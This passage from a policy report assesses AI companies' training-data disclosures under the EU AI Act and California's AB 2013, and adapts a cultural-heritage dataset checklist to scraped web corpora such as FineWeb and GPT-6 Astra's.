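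Neither total is exact. Microsoft wrote 12 of the 16 summaries still waiting for a grade, several of them for older models such as Phi-1. The list of missing summaries is the lab's preliminary view, and companies may disagree with it. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 models, but it publishes one document per model family. OpenAI accounts for four, and it states that its summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which might include many models. The lab, AIAL, conceded in August that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol derives from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one, but outsiders can't tell whether Sol does.

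| Developer | Graded summaries | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A, A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+, A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+, A+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+, B | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C, C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C (one C+) | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The 21 graded summaries from Google, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all received a C or C+ for transparency, and none received better than a C for usefulness. Some lost points because they were hard to find. AIAL came across several companies' summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI links to its own from a help page, not from the model's documentation.

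### Inside three summaries

Some of the documents are worth reading because a letter grade can't show what a company left out. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 are typical of the large companies' summaries. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers version 1.5 of Apertus, an open model.

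| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | 18 datasets, with links |
| Licensed data | "Other" | Yes | No |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | "Yes", no name |
| Scraped domains | Types of site | Types of site; endings such as .com | Blank |
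| Models that generated synthetic data | Three GPT models, plus unnamed specialised ones | Types of model | "Yes", no names |

None of the three developers names any domain it scraped. OpenAI mentions patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", among others. Anthropic mentions mathematics and document-sharing sites, and adds that its data includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which excludes very little of the web. AIAL found in August that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them.

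Unclear rules only partly excuse the companies. Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex, in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (2025), that the Commission hadn't made clear whether to rank domains all together or separately for text, images and other types of data. Either ranking would produce a list, so the confusion can't explain why there is none. Open Future had predicted that the big developers' lists would be nearly identical, but nobody can check this yet without the lists.

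The omission also lowers the grades considerably. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary for that model 47.5% for usefulness, a D+. Based on the published weights, an accessible and readable list of domains would alone raise the score to roughly 65%, a C+.

The answers on public datasets give almost as little detail. OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but names only Common Crawl, for text. Under the template's 3% threshold, OpenAI could leave all its image datasets unnamed only if it had used at least 34 of them, none much larger than the rest, which is possible but seems unlikely.

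OpenAI describes its data from brokers and other third parties as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It uses the same sentence, changing only the model's name, in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. The template allows a general description here, but a reader can't tell from these summaries whether OpenAI bought any new data between one model and the next.

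Some answers raise questions that the grades don't capture. OpenAI names GPTBot as its only crawler and dates its crawling from "approximately March 2013", more than two years before the company existed. OpenAI presumably included pages that someone else had crawled, but it doesn't say who crawled them. Anthropic covers its printed books with one sentence, "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts", which would give a library that supplied books no information about them.

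Even the readers who should benefit most from a summary by category learn little from these documents. A business with Portuguese customers would learn from OpenAI only that the corpus has "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. Anthropic names seven languages as examples, and Portuguese isn't one of them. The size bands don't help either, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's model with three billion parameters both fall in the top band for text, as Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

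The companies disclose more about how their crawlers behave. Both OpenAI and Anthropic name their crawler, link to instructions for blocking it and describe how it treats paywalls, passwords and robots.txt files. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* contains much the same information about Anthropic's crawler. Stanford's research centre CRFM compiled the report for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular comparison of how much AI companies disclose.

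OpenAI also says it "takes steps" to apply refusals of GPTBot to public web datasets that other crawlers collected, where the signals are available. If it does this thoroughly, a library that blocked GPTBot but forgot Common Crawl's crawler has less to worry about, but the wording doesn't commit OpenAI to being thorough. AIAL found similar wording throughout the summaries, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" take certain measures against illegal content.

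The Swiss summary is much more informative on datasets. It names and describes six datasets each for text, audio and images, and links to a full list. It also explains that the team handled opt-outs by checking which sites were refusing common AI crawlers in January 2025, then removing those sites' pages from all its web data, including crawls from as far back as 2013. An outsider can look up a page in the named datasets and apply the same rule. But the team ticked "Yes" for crawlers and for synthetic data without giving details of either.

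### Curated data or open data?

The tracker seems to support the idea that curated data leads to good documentation. Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, has the best grades, and Bria AI, which reports training only on licensed material, also does well.

Apertus is a counterexample to this explanation. In slides about the model, Schlag (2026) describes its data as "primarily sourced from CommonCrawl". Excluding sites that had opted out removed only 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The result is still a scraped corpus by any ordinary definition, yet its documentation got the highest marks of the first five.

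Apertus and Pleias both release their data. A developer that has already published a dataset reveals nothing new to rivals or claimants by naming it. Openness therefore explains the grades better than curation does. The two are hard to separate completely, because a developer that intends to publish its corpus has a good reason to choose material it is allowed to publish.

The scoring rules also favour models with simple sources. Here are the transparency scores for three models by section. The Apertus figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026), which covers the first version, and the Claude figures come from the lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

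| Section | Apertus | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 50% | 36% |
| Private datasets | 100% (none used) | 35% | 35% |
| Scraped data | 100% (no crawler) | 73% | 65% |
| User data | 100% (none used) | 74% | 45% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% (none used) | 93% | 51% |
| Data processing | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The Swiss team earned four of its six perfect scores by answering "No". It hadn't run a crawler for the first version, so most of the 46 metrics on scraped data didn't apply, even though nearly all the text came from the web. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions on every type of source. It would be unfair to penalize a developer for not describing data it never used, but the percentages are then based on different sets of questions.

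The fairest comparison uses the sections that applied to all three. Apertus is only slightly ahead on general information, ten points ahead on processing, and at least 50 points ahead on public datasets. Much of the open projects' lead over the large companies therefore comes from naming the public datasets they used.

The next version of Apertus showed how sensitive the grades are to missing details in one section. For version 1.5, the team ticked "Yes" for crawlers but left out the details. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the section on scraped data 2.35% for transparency. The overall score fell from 92.9% to 54.2%, although the other sections scored almost the same as before. This put the Apertus summary, which links to 18 datasets, 13 points below the GPT-5.5 summary, which names one dataset.

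Part of this fall comes from how the overall score is calculated. Blankvoort and colleagues' paper describes it as an average of the section scores, which would have left Apertus 1.5 at about 83%. The lab's published totals add up all the weighted points instead, so a section with many heavily weighted questions counts for much more. The tracker's December grades for Apertus 1.5 are B+ and A+, possibly because the team had corrected the form.

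The evaluators also seem to have overlooked a blank answer about synthetic data. They gave Apertus 1.5 full marks there, as if the team had used none, but the archived form has "Yes" ticked and nothing after it. The same omission lost the team many marks under scraped data. The team also writes that it excludes datasets whose licences require users to share their own work on the same terms, yet it lists such a licence for one of its speech datasets. It may have used only a part with a freer licence, as it did for two others. These are small slips for evaluators who have read dozens of long forms, but they are a reason not to make much of a few points' difference between two models.

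Optional information affects the grades less than the paper suggests. Blankvoort and colleagues write that they count it as compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer more, but the published percentages suggest that evaluators didn't penalise blank comment boxes. They did deduct points from OpenAI for leaving out details that the template only recommends, so a company can comply with the Act and still get a poor grade. This can happen most easily with private data, where the Commission deliberately asks for little. Leaving out the domain list is different, because the template requires one.

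### California's statements and xAI's lawsuit

California's law, AB 2013, has also produced documents, though nobody has graded them as systematically. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

*Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a Model Republic newsletter article, criticizes Anthropic's statement and argues that companies should respect the spirit of a law that passed almost unanimously, not just formally comply with it. It also faults the law, AB 2013, for requiring developers to disclose when they first used their datasets, but not whether the training data contained material on biological weapons, child abuse images or test questions, or how they filtered these out. The complaint is fair, because a company can give exact dates without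 telling the public anything it needs to know.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to avoid publishing any statement. It filed the suit in the last days of December, just before the law took effect, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that its datasets, and the ways it uses them, are valuable because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech, property and due process, among other things.

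On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company appealed and told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

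In July the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief arguing that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about their own systems, and that disclosure laws can help users make informed choices (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). This position is notable for an organisation devoted to free speech, since xAI presents the law as an attack on free speech. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

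Meanwhile, xAI published an EU summary for its model Grok 4.5. Maynard found that the company answered "Yes" to all six types of source: public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic data. Since xAI has published these facts in Europe, it can hardly claim that they are secret in California. Its argument still has some force for which particular datasets it used, since it hasn't published that in Europe either. But AB 2013 asks only for a high-level summary, so a court may never need to decide how much detail would be too much.

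### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes. He had found the office's approach very cooperative until then, and he reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models.

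Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail in an interview that month, reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some hadn't published a summary, and some hadn't answered earlier informal questions. Virkkunen didn't name any of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

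A company that ignores a request will get a second one, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores both. This should work well against missing summaries. It is less clear that the Commission will pursue companies that have published vague summaries, since Virkkunen mentioned only those that had published nothing or had not answered.

The domain lists would be the easiest place to start. The AI Office can see that a field for domain names contains no domain names without inspecting a corpus or settling what "sufficiently detailed" means. Checking a list's accuracy would be harder because the office would need the company's crawl records, which the lab in Dublin has no way of getting.

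## Which checklist items transfer to a scraped corpus

A company can fill in the whole EU template without releasing any data, but Candela and colleagues wrote their eleven-item checklist for heritage institutions, on the assumption that a library wants other people to download and use its collection. Five of the items therefore make little sense for a corpus that stays closed. Three others apply to a scraped corpus almost unchanged, and the remaining three apply with a different meaning.

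| Item | Placement | Meaning for a scraped corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licence | Meaning changes | Permission to reuse the compilation, seldom the pages in it |
| 2. Suggested citation | Carries over | A name and version that identify the data a model was trained on |
| 3. Documentation | Carries over | An account of sources, selection and processing |
| 4. Public platform | Presupposes release | A place to download the corpus |
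| 5. Examples of use | Presupposes release | Code or studies that others can repeat |
| 6. Structure | Meaning changes | The parts of the corpus and their shares |
| 7. Machine-readable metadata | Carries over | A standard description of the corpus as a whole |
| 8. Collaborative platform | Presupposes release | An entry that users of the data can improve |
| 9. API | Presupposes release | An interface for retrieving records |
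| 10. Portal page | Presupposes release | A page that presents the data to users |
| 11. Terms of use | Meaning changes | The scraped sites' terms as well as the developer's own |

### Documentation, metadata and citation

The documentation item transfers easily to a scraped corpus. Any developer can describe a corpus, whether or not it is released, and the checklist requires so little documentation that even a vague summary is enough.

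Standard metadata also works for scraped data, because vocabularies such as DCAT describe a dataset as a whole. A Danish government catalogue of language resources has a record for *FineWeb 2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, with the usual fields for publication date, access rights and update frequency. The record also shows that readers may learn little from such fields. Its subject is "government and the public sector", which fits few web pages, and the period covered is blank. The provenance field names Common Crawl as the origin and refers to its terms of use, in two short sentences.

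Closed corpora could have similar records, since the EU template already has fixed fields. But each company publishes its summary in its own format, and there is no central registry. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* converts the published documents into a table with one row for each answer, so the conversion is possible. The European Commission said in 2025 that it aimed to offer the template as an online form, which could make this conversion unnecessary.

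The placement of the citation is harder to defend. A closed corpus needs an identifier too, because people who study or buy a model need to know which data it was trained on, even if they can't see the data. The name "Common Crawl" isn't enough, since two models trained on it may share only a few snapshots. KU Leuven Libraries had no suggested citation for its hackathon datasets because people outside the university couldn't access them, but archives give reference numbers even to files the public can't yet open.

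### Licences, terms and structure

The checklist calls for checking the licence of every item, but the compiler of a web corpus can't do this and can license only its own work of selecting and arranging the pages. The EU template includes a similar warning that a dataset may be free to download even if its content is not free of rights.

A licence on a web corpus as a compilation lets people copy and share the dataset without asking its compiler, so failing the corpus outright on the licence item seems too harsh. With a closed corpus, there is nothing to license to outsiders, so it is more useful to ask what permission the developer had to copy the material.

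Terms of use change in the same way. A library sets terms for its users, but a developer that scrapes the web is itself a user, under terms set by millions of site owners. Candela and colleagues mention that the Royal Danish Library's terms explain how to report content that violates someone's rights. This part of the item carries over directly, and it is at least as necessary for pages that nobody read before copying them.

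For a released corpus, structure can mean sensible folders and file names, as it does in a library. Outsiders have no use for the folder names of a closed corpus, but they do need to know its parts: the sources, the stages of training and the share of each. A developer might reply that this information belongs under documentation. If so, structure should be grouped with the items that assume the corpus has been released.

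### Platform, API and the other release items

A public platform and examples of use clearly depend on release. The other three are less clear-cut:

- **API.** A developer could let outsiders query a corpus without handing it over. Marone and Van Durme's hashed filter, which shows whether a passage is in a corpus, could serve this purpose. An API of that kind would belong with the items whose meaning changes.
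- **Portal page.** OpenAI has a help page that lists its training summaries. It presents documents about the data, though, and offers nothing to a person who wants to use the data.
- **Collaborative platform.** Anyone could create a Wikidata entry for a closed corpus today. Contributors would have little to add to the developer's own description.

KU Leuven's library counted an internal portal as its platform, and participants could connect the university's supercomputers to the data through an API. An AI company could argue that it can tick the same items because its engineers have a portal and an API too. The library's ticks were reasonable because it had made the datasets for its internal users. But if a corpus's documentation is supposed to serve the public, access for the company's own staff shouldn't count.

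### FineWeb and GPT-6 Astra

This section applies the checklist as written to two real corpora. The first is FineWeb, an openly published corpus of English web text that Hugging Face first released in April 2024. The second is the closed corpus behind GPT-6 Astra, which outsiders know mainly from OpenAI's seven-page public summary.

| Item | FineWeb | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licence | Yes: ODC-By, which requires credit | No |
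| 2. Suggested citation | Yes: a reference and a DOI | No |
| 3. Documentation | Yes: dataset card, datasheet, article and web report | Yes: public summary |
| 4. Public platform | Yes: Hugging Face | No |
| 5. Examples of use | Yes: sample code and trained models | No |
| 6. Structure | Yes: one part per snapshot, nine fields per record | No |
| 7. Machine-readable metadata | Yes: a Croissant file | No: a PDF form |
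| 8. Collaborative platform | No entry listed | No |
| 9. API | Yes: programs can stream the records | No |
| 10. Portal page | Yes | No, though the help page comes close |
| 11. Terms of use | Yes: ODC-By and Common Crawl's terms | No |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** |

Most of the evidence for FineWeb comes from its dataset card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, and from the *FineWeb Datasheet*, a supplement to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues' article *The FineWeb Datasets*. FineWeb gets ten ticks, as the Library of Congress's stereograph cards did in the 2023 assessment, and lacks the same item. The National Library of Scotland's encyclopedias got nine.

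Yet FineWeb leaves the rights to its pages unsettled. The card's sample record contains a few sentences from a British recipe site about a peanut-flavoured crème brûlée. The record includes the page's address, the second at which Common Crawl copied it, and the location of the original page code. It has no field for an author, a licence or an opt-out signal, so it shows where Hugging Face got the text but not whether the writer agreed to its use.

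Even when a page names a rightsholder, the name appears only in the text. One record in Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu*, a subset of pages that a classifier rated as educational, credits Douglas Von Gausig as "recordist; copyright holder". That probably refers to a sound recording that was on the original page but isn't in the text corpus. Software that copied such names into a rights field would list the wrong rightsholder for some of the text.

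Cargnelutti and colleagues looked up the copyright status of every volume in the Harvard books dataset, but it would have missed the licence tick at launch because its licence was noncommercial. FineWeb gets that tick although nobody checked the rights in any of its pages. A stricter assessor could withhold it, because the checklist's explanation requires attention to every item's licence, but FineWeb would still have nine ticks.

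GPT-6 Astra's corpus meets only one checklist item, documentation. A generous assessor could also count the help page as a portal and the summary's title, version number and date as a citation, for a total of three. The corpus behind Claude Opus 5 scores no higher, since Anthropic also provides a summary but no data.

If OpenAI uploaded its whole corpus to Hugging Face with a licence on the compilation, a suggested citation, a Croissant file and some sample code, its score would rise from one to about ten, even though OpenAI would have learned nothing new about who wrote the pages. If it instead spent a year tracing the author and licence of every page but kept the results private, its score would stay at one. Naming every Common Crawl snapshot and every domain it had scraped wouldn't raise the score either, because OpenAI already has the tick for documentation.

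The closed corpus fails the checklist mainly because it is unpublished. The checklist measures readiness for reuse far more than knowledge of origin, and Candela and colleagues describe an assessment as indicating "the level of readiness for potential computational use". In a library, readiness and knowledge of origin often go together, because staff usually have to find out where an item came from before they can license it, as meemoo did with its photographs. A web corpus can be ready for reuse without anyone having traced where its contents came from.

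### What the heritage datasheet adds

The template by Alkemade and colleagues covers much of what the checklist leaves out, including layers of selection, processing, versions, known limitations and a contact for corrections. Its question on digitisation needs the most rewriting for a scraped corpus, because institutions use it to explain how scanning added "another layer of selection" to what they already held. A crawl doesn't start from an existing collection, but it still involves layers of selection.

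| Layer | Question for a scraped corpus | FineWeb | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed sites | Where did the crawler start, and how did it choose which links to follow? If someone else ran the crawl, which snapshots did the developer use? | 110 named Common Crawl snapshots; nothing on how Common Crawl chose pages | Common Crawl, without snapshots; GPTBot, without starting points |
| Exclusions | Which sites did the developer leave out because of refusals, paywalls, blocklists or legal demands? | Malicious and adult sites; unnamed domains after a legal demand | Refusals of GPTBot; paywalled pages; a US government list of piracy sites, used "as a signal" |
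| Filters | What did each filter remove, how much, and how did that change the mixture? | Filters in order, with the code | Filtering for "quality and safety" |
| Mixture weights | What share of the training text came from each source, and how often did the model see it? | Only one source, but with repeated pages | Nothing |

The question on weights matters even for FineWeb, which draws on a single source. Hugging Face removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that Common Crawl copied fifty times could appear fifty times. According to the datasheet, keeping only one document per web address would have removed 71.5% of the tokens at a stage when the corpus had 20 trillion. The team tried this, but models trained on the smaller version did worse, so it kept the duplicates. The repeats give extra weight to pages that stay online for years and that Common Crawl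 revisits.

Refusals also skew a crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited websites. A quarter of the top thousand restricted AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the whole million, and 34.2% of news outlets refused GPTBot. A developer that respects refusals will therefore lose popular sites and news more often than other material. This effect doesn't justify ignoring refusals, but the documentation should mention it, just as a library should mention that it scanned its deteriorating newspapers first.

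Developers can describe filters well. The FineWeb datasheet compares the topics in FineWeb with those in its educational subset. The share of pages on education and teaching is 3.2 percentage points higher in the subset, and the share on business, finance and law is lower by the same amount. Kili Technology's *FineWeb2 Dataset Guide* reports that FineWeb2 includes the documents its filters removed, in separate files for each language, so anyone who suspects that a filter discriminated against a dialect can read the removed documents.

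FineWeb also documents its processing well. Each record points to the original file at Common Crawl, so users can compare the cleaned text with the raw page. The card explains that software replaced email addresses and public IP addresses with substitutes. It also discloses that telephone numbers were left in, because a search for them would have caught too many other numbers.

Its record on versions is more mixed. The card logs changes, and earlier versions remain available. In a January 2025 update, Hugging Face added about 400 billion tokens that a fault had left out of nine snapshots, and removed certain domains after receiving a cease-and-desist notice. The log doesn't name the domains, and people can still download their text from the older versions unless Hugging Face edited those too. A developer that reports using "FineWeb" without giving the version hasn't disclosed whether it trained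 on those sites.

The card is also out of date. Its summary still describes 96 snapshots up to April 2024, although the table above it runs to June 2025. That table lists and counts the October 2021 snapshot twice, so the stated total of 18.5 trillion tokens should be about 18.3 trillion. Readers can easily find such errors when a developer publishes a figure for each snapshot, but not when it gives only a rough total, like OpenAI's "more than 10 trillion tokens".

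OpenAI has a different problem with versions. Its summary, marked version 1, is supposed to cover all later releases of the model, but it gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for at least some of the data. If a later release uses newer data, OpenAI will have to update the summary, and readers will need a change log to see what is new.

On known gaps, FineWeb's card warns that the corpus probably contains little computer code and that harmful text remains. The datasheet adds a short bias analysis, which found "man" more common than other gender terms and "christian" more common than other religious ones. Neither document says which groups write little on the English-language web, though that is closer to what a heritage curator means by a gap. OpenAI's summary says only that its corpus "aims to provide" broad coverage.

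The last addition, a contact for corrections, has to serve more people for a scraped corpus than it does in a library. Alkemade and colleagues want users to be able to correct the datasheet. People who write in about a scraped corpus may instead want their own details removed, and FineWeb has a form for this. OpenAI's summary has a postal address in Dublin and a link to a privacy portal, but no channel for reporting errors in the summary. Removing details from a dataset doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or models they have already trained, so the contact page should explain these limits.

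Developers also need a plan for sources that disappear. AIAL found that companies rarely describe what they do when someone takes down a public dataset they used, as happened with Books3. A developer could give each of its sources one of the heritage template's four maintenance labels, which range from "Regularly Updated" to "Deprecated".

### What neither heritage document covers

Neither the checklist nor the template has questions on crawlers, opt-out signals, the share of text from each domain or user data. A library describing its own holdings has no reason to report how it crawled other people's websites or what its readers typed. The template partly covers synthetic data, with a prompt on whether people or machines produced the source material, but it doesn't cover which model generated the text or what that model was trained on.

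The name of a crawler is the most practical of these facts, because site owners need it to refuse that crawler specifically. AIAL found that some companies, including Mistral, had left it out. A useful entry also gives the crawler's purpose and the dates to which the description applies, because companies change what their crawlers do. According to PPC Land, OpenAI revised its crawler documentation on 9 December 2025 and dropped the wording on robots.txt for ChatGPT-User, an agent that fetches pages at users' request.

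The choice of crawler also affects which opt-outs a developer encounters. PPC Land cites a count from August 2024 in which 35.7% of the thousand largest sites refused OpenAI's GPTBot and 22.1% refused Common Crawl's CCBot. At least 13.6% of those sites therefore refused OpenAI's crawler but allowed Common Crawl's. FineWeb's dataset card doesn't mention opt-out signals. Hugging Face built FineWeb from Common Crawl's data, so both Hugging Face and any company that trains on FineWeb rely on whichever opt-outs Common Crawl respected.

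Each domain's share of a corpus would show whether the corpus depends heavily on a few sites. The EU template requires a list of large domains but not their shares. Hugging Face's earlier proposal, *EU Training Data Transparency*, recommended documenting the domains that supply the most text. FineWeb's card doesn't rank domains by how much text they supply, but anyone can calculate this from the URLs in its records.

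Questions about user data and synthetic data need more than a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 covers feedback, chats that users agreed to share, and its own employees' use of unreleased models. Neither company states how much of the corpus this data makes up.

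For synthetic data, the EU template leaves out models that only clean or enrich other text, so it would not cover the method behind FineWeb-Edu. Llama 3 graded sample pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those grades selected the pages for the subset. One company's model therefore largely determined which pages were included, even though every word may come from a web page. The FineWeb datasheet includes the full instructions given to Llama, and other developers could easily do the same for their models.

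### An adapted checklist

The table below contains the items that carry over, reworded versions of those whose meaning changes, and the missing questions. If a developer releases its corpus with the code, anyone with enough computing power can check many of the answers. The right-hand column covers corpora that stay closed. An auditor is an independent person with access to the company's data and records.

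| What the developer publishes | Who could verify it for a closed corpus |
|---|---|
| 1. Name and version of the corpus, with a dated log of changes | An auditor; outsiders can only compare successive documents |
| 2. Public datasets by name and version, including each Common Crawl snapshot | Anyone can see what the datasets contain; only an auditor can confirm their use |
| 3. Crawlers' names, operators, purposes and dates of activity | Site owners, from their server logs |
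| 4. Opt-out signals respected, when, and whether this included other people's crawls | Site owners for the crawler's visits; an auditor for pages removed later |
| 5. Seed sites, exclusions, filters and mixture weights | An auditor, by running the filters on a sample |
| 6. Largest domains and their shares of the text | Site owners can check that their entry is plausible; an auditor can count |
| 7. Evidence of permission for each source, and the share for which it is unknown | Licensors for their own contracts; an auditor for the rest |
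| 8. User data, by product, with default settings and amounts | Users for the settings; a data protection authority or an auditor for the amounts |
| 9. Synthetic data and its share, with the models that generated or selected text | Outside suppliers of those models, if they kept logs; otherwise an auditor |
| 10. Known gaps in languages, places and groups of people | An auditor for languages; for groups of people, often nobody |
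| 11. A machine-readable copy of these answers | Anyone |
| 12. A contact for corrections and removals, with a deadline for replies | Anyone who writes to it |

Outside the developer, site owners have the best evidence of what was crawled. Their logs record which crawler visited, when, and which pages it fetched. Another scraper could identify itself as GPTBot, but OpenAI publishes GPTBot's IP addresses, so a site owner can check whether the visit came from OpenAI. Site owners can't tell from the logs whether a page was kept after filtering.

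Developers will resist disclosing mixture weights more than any other item, because the weights are trade secrets. A developer could publish ranges, such as 10% to 20% for code, and show an auditor the exact figures. Permission is hard to document because the honest answer for most web pages is "unknown", so graders should give "unknown" more credit than no answer.
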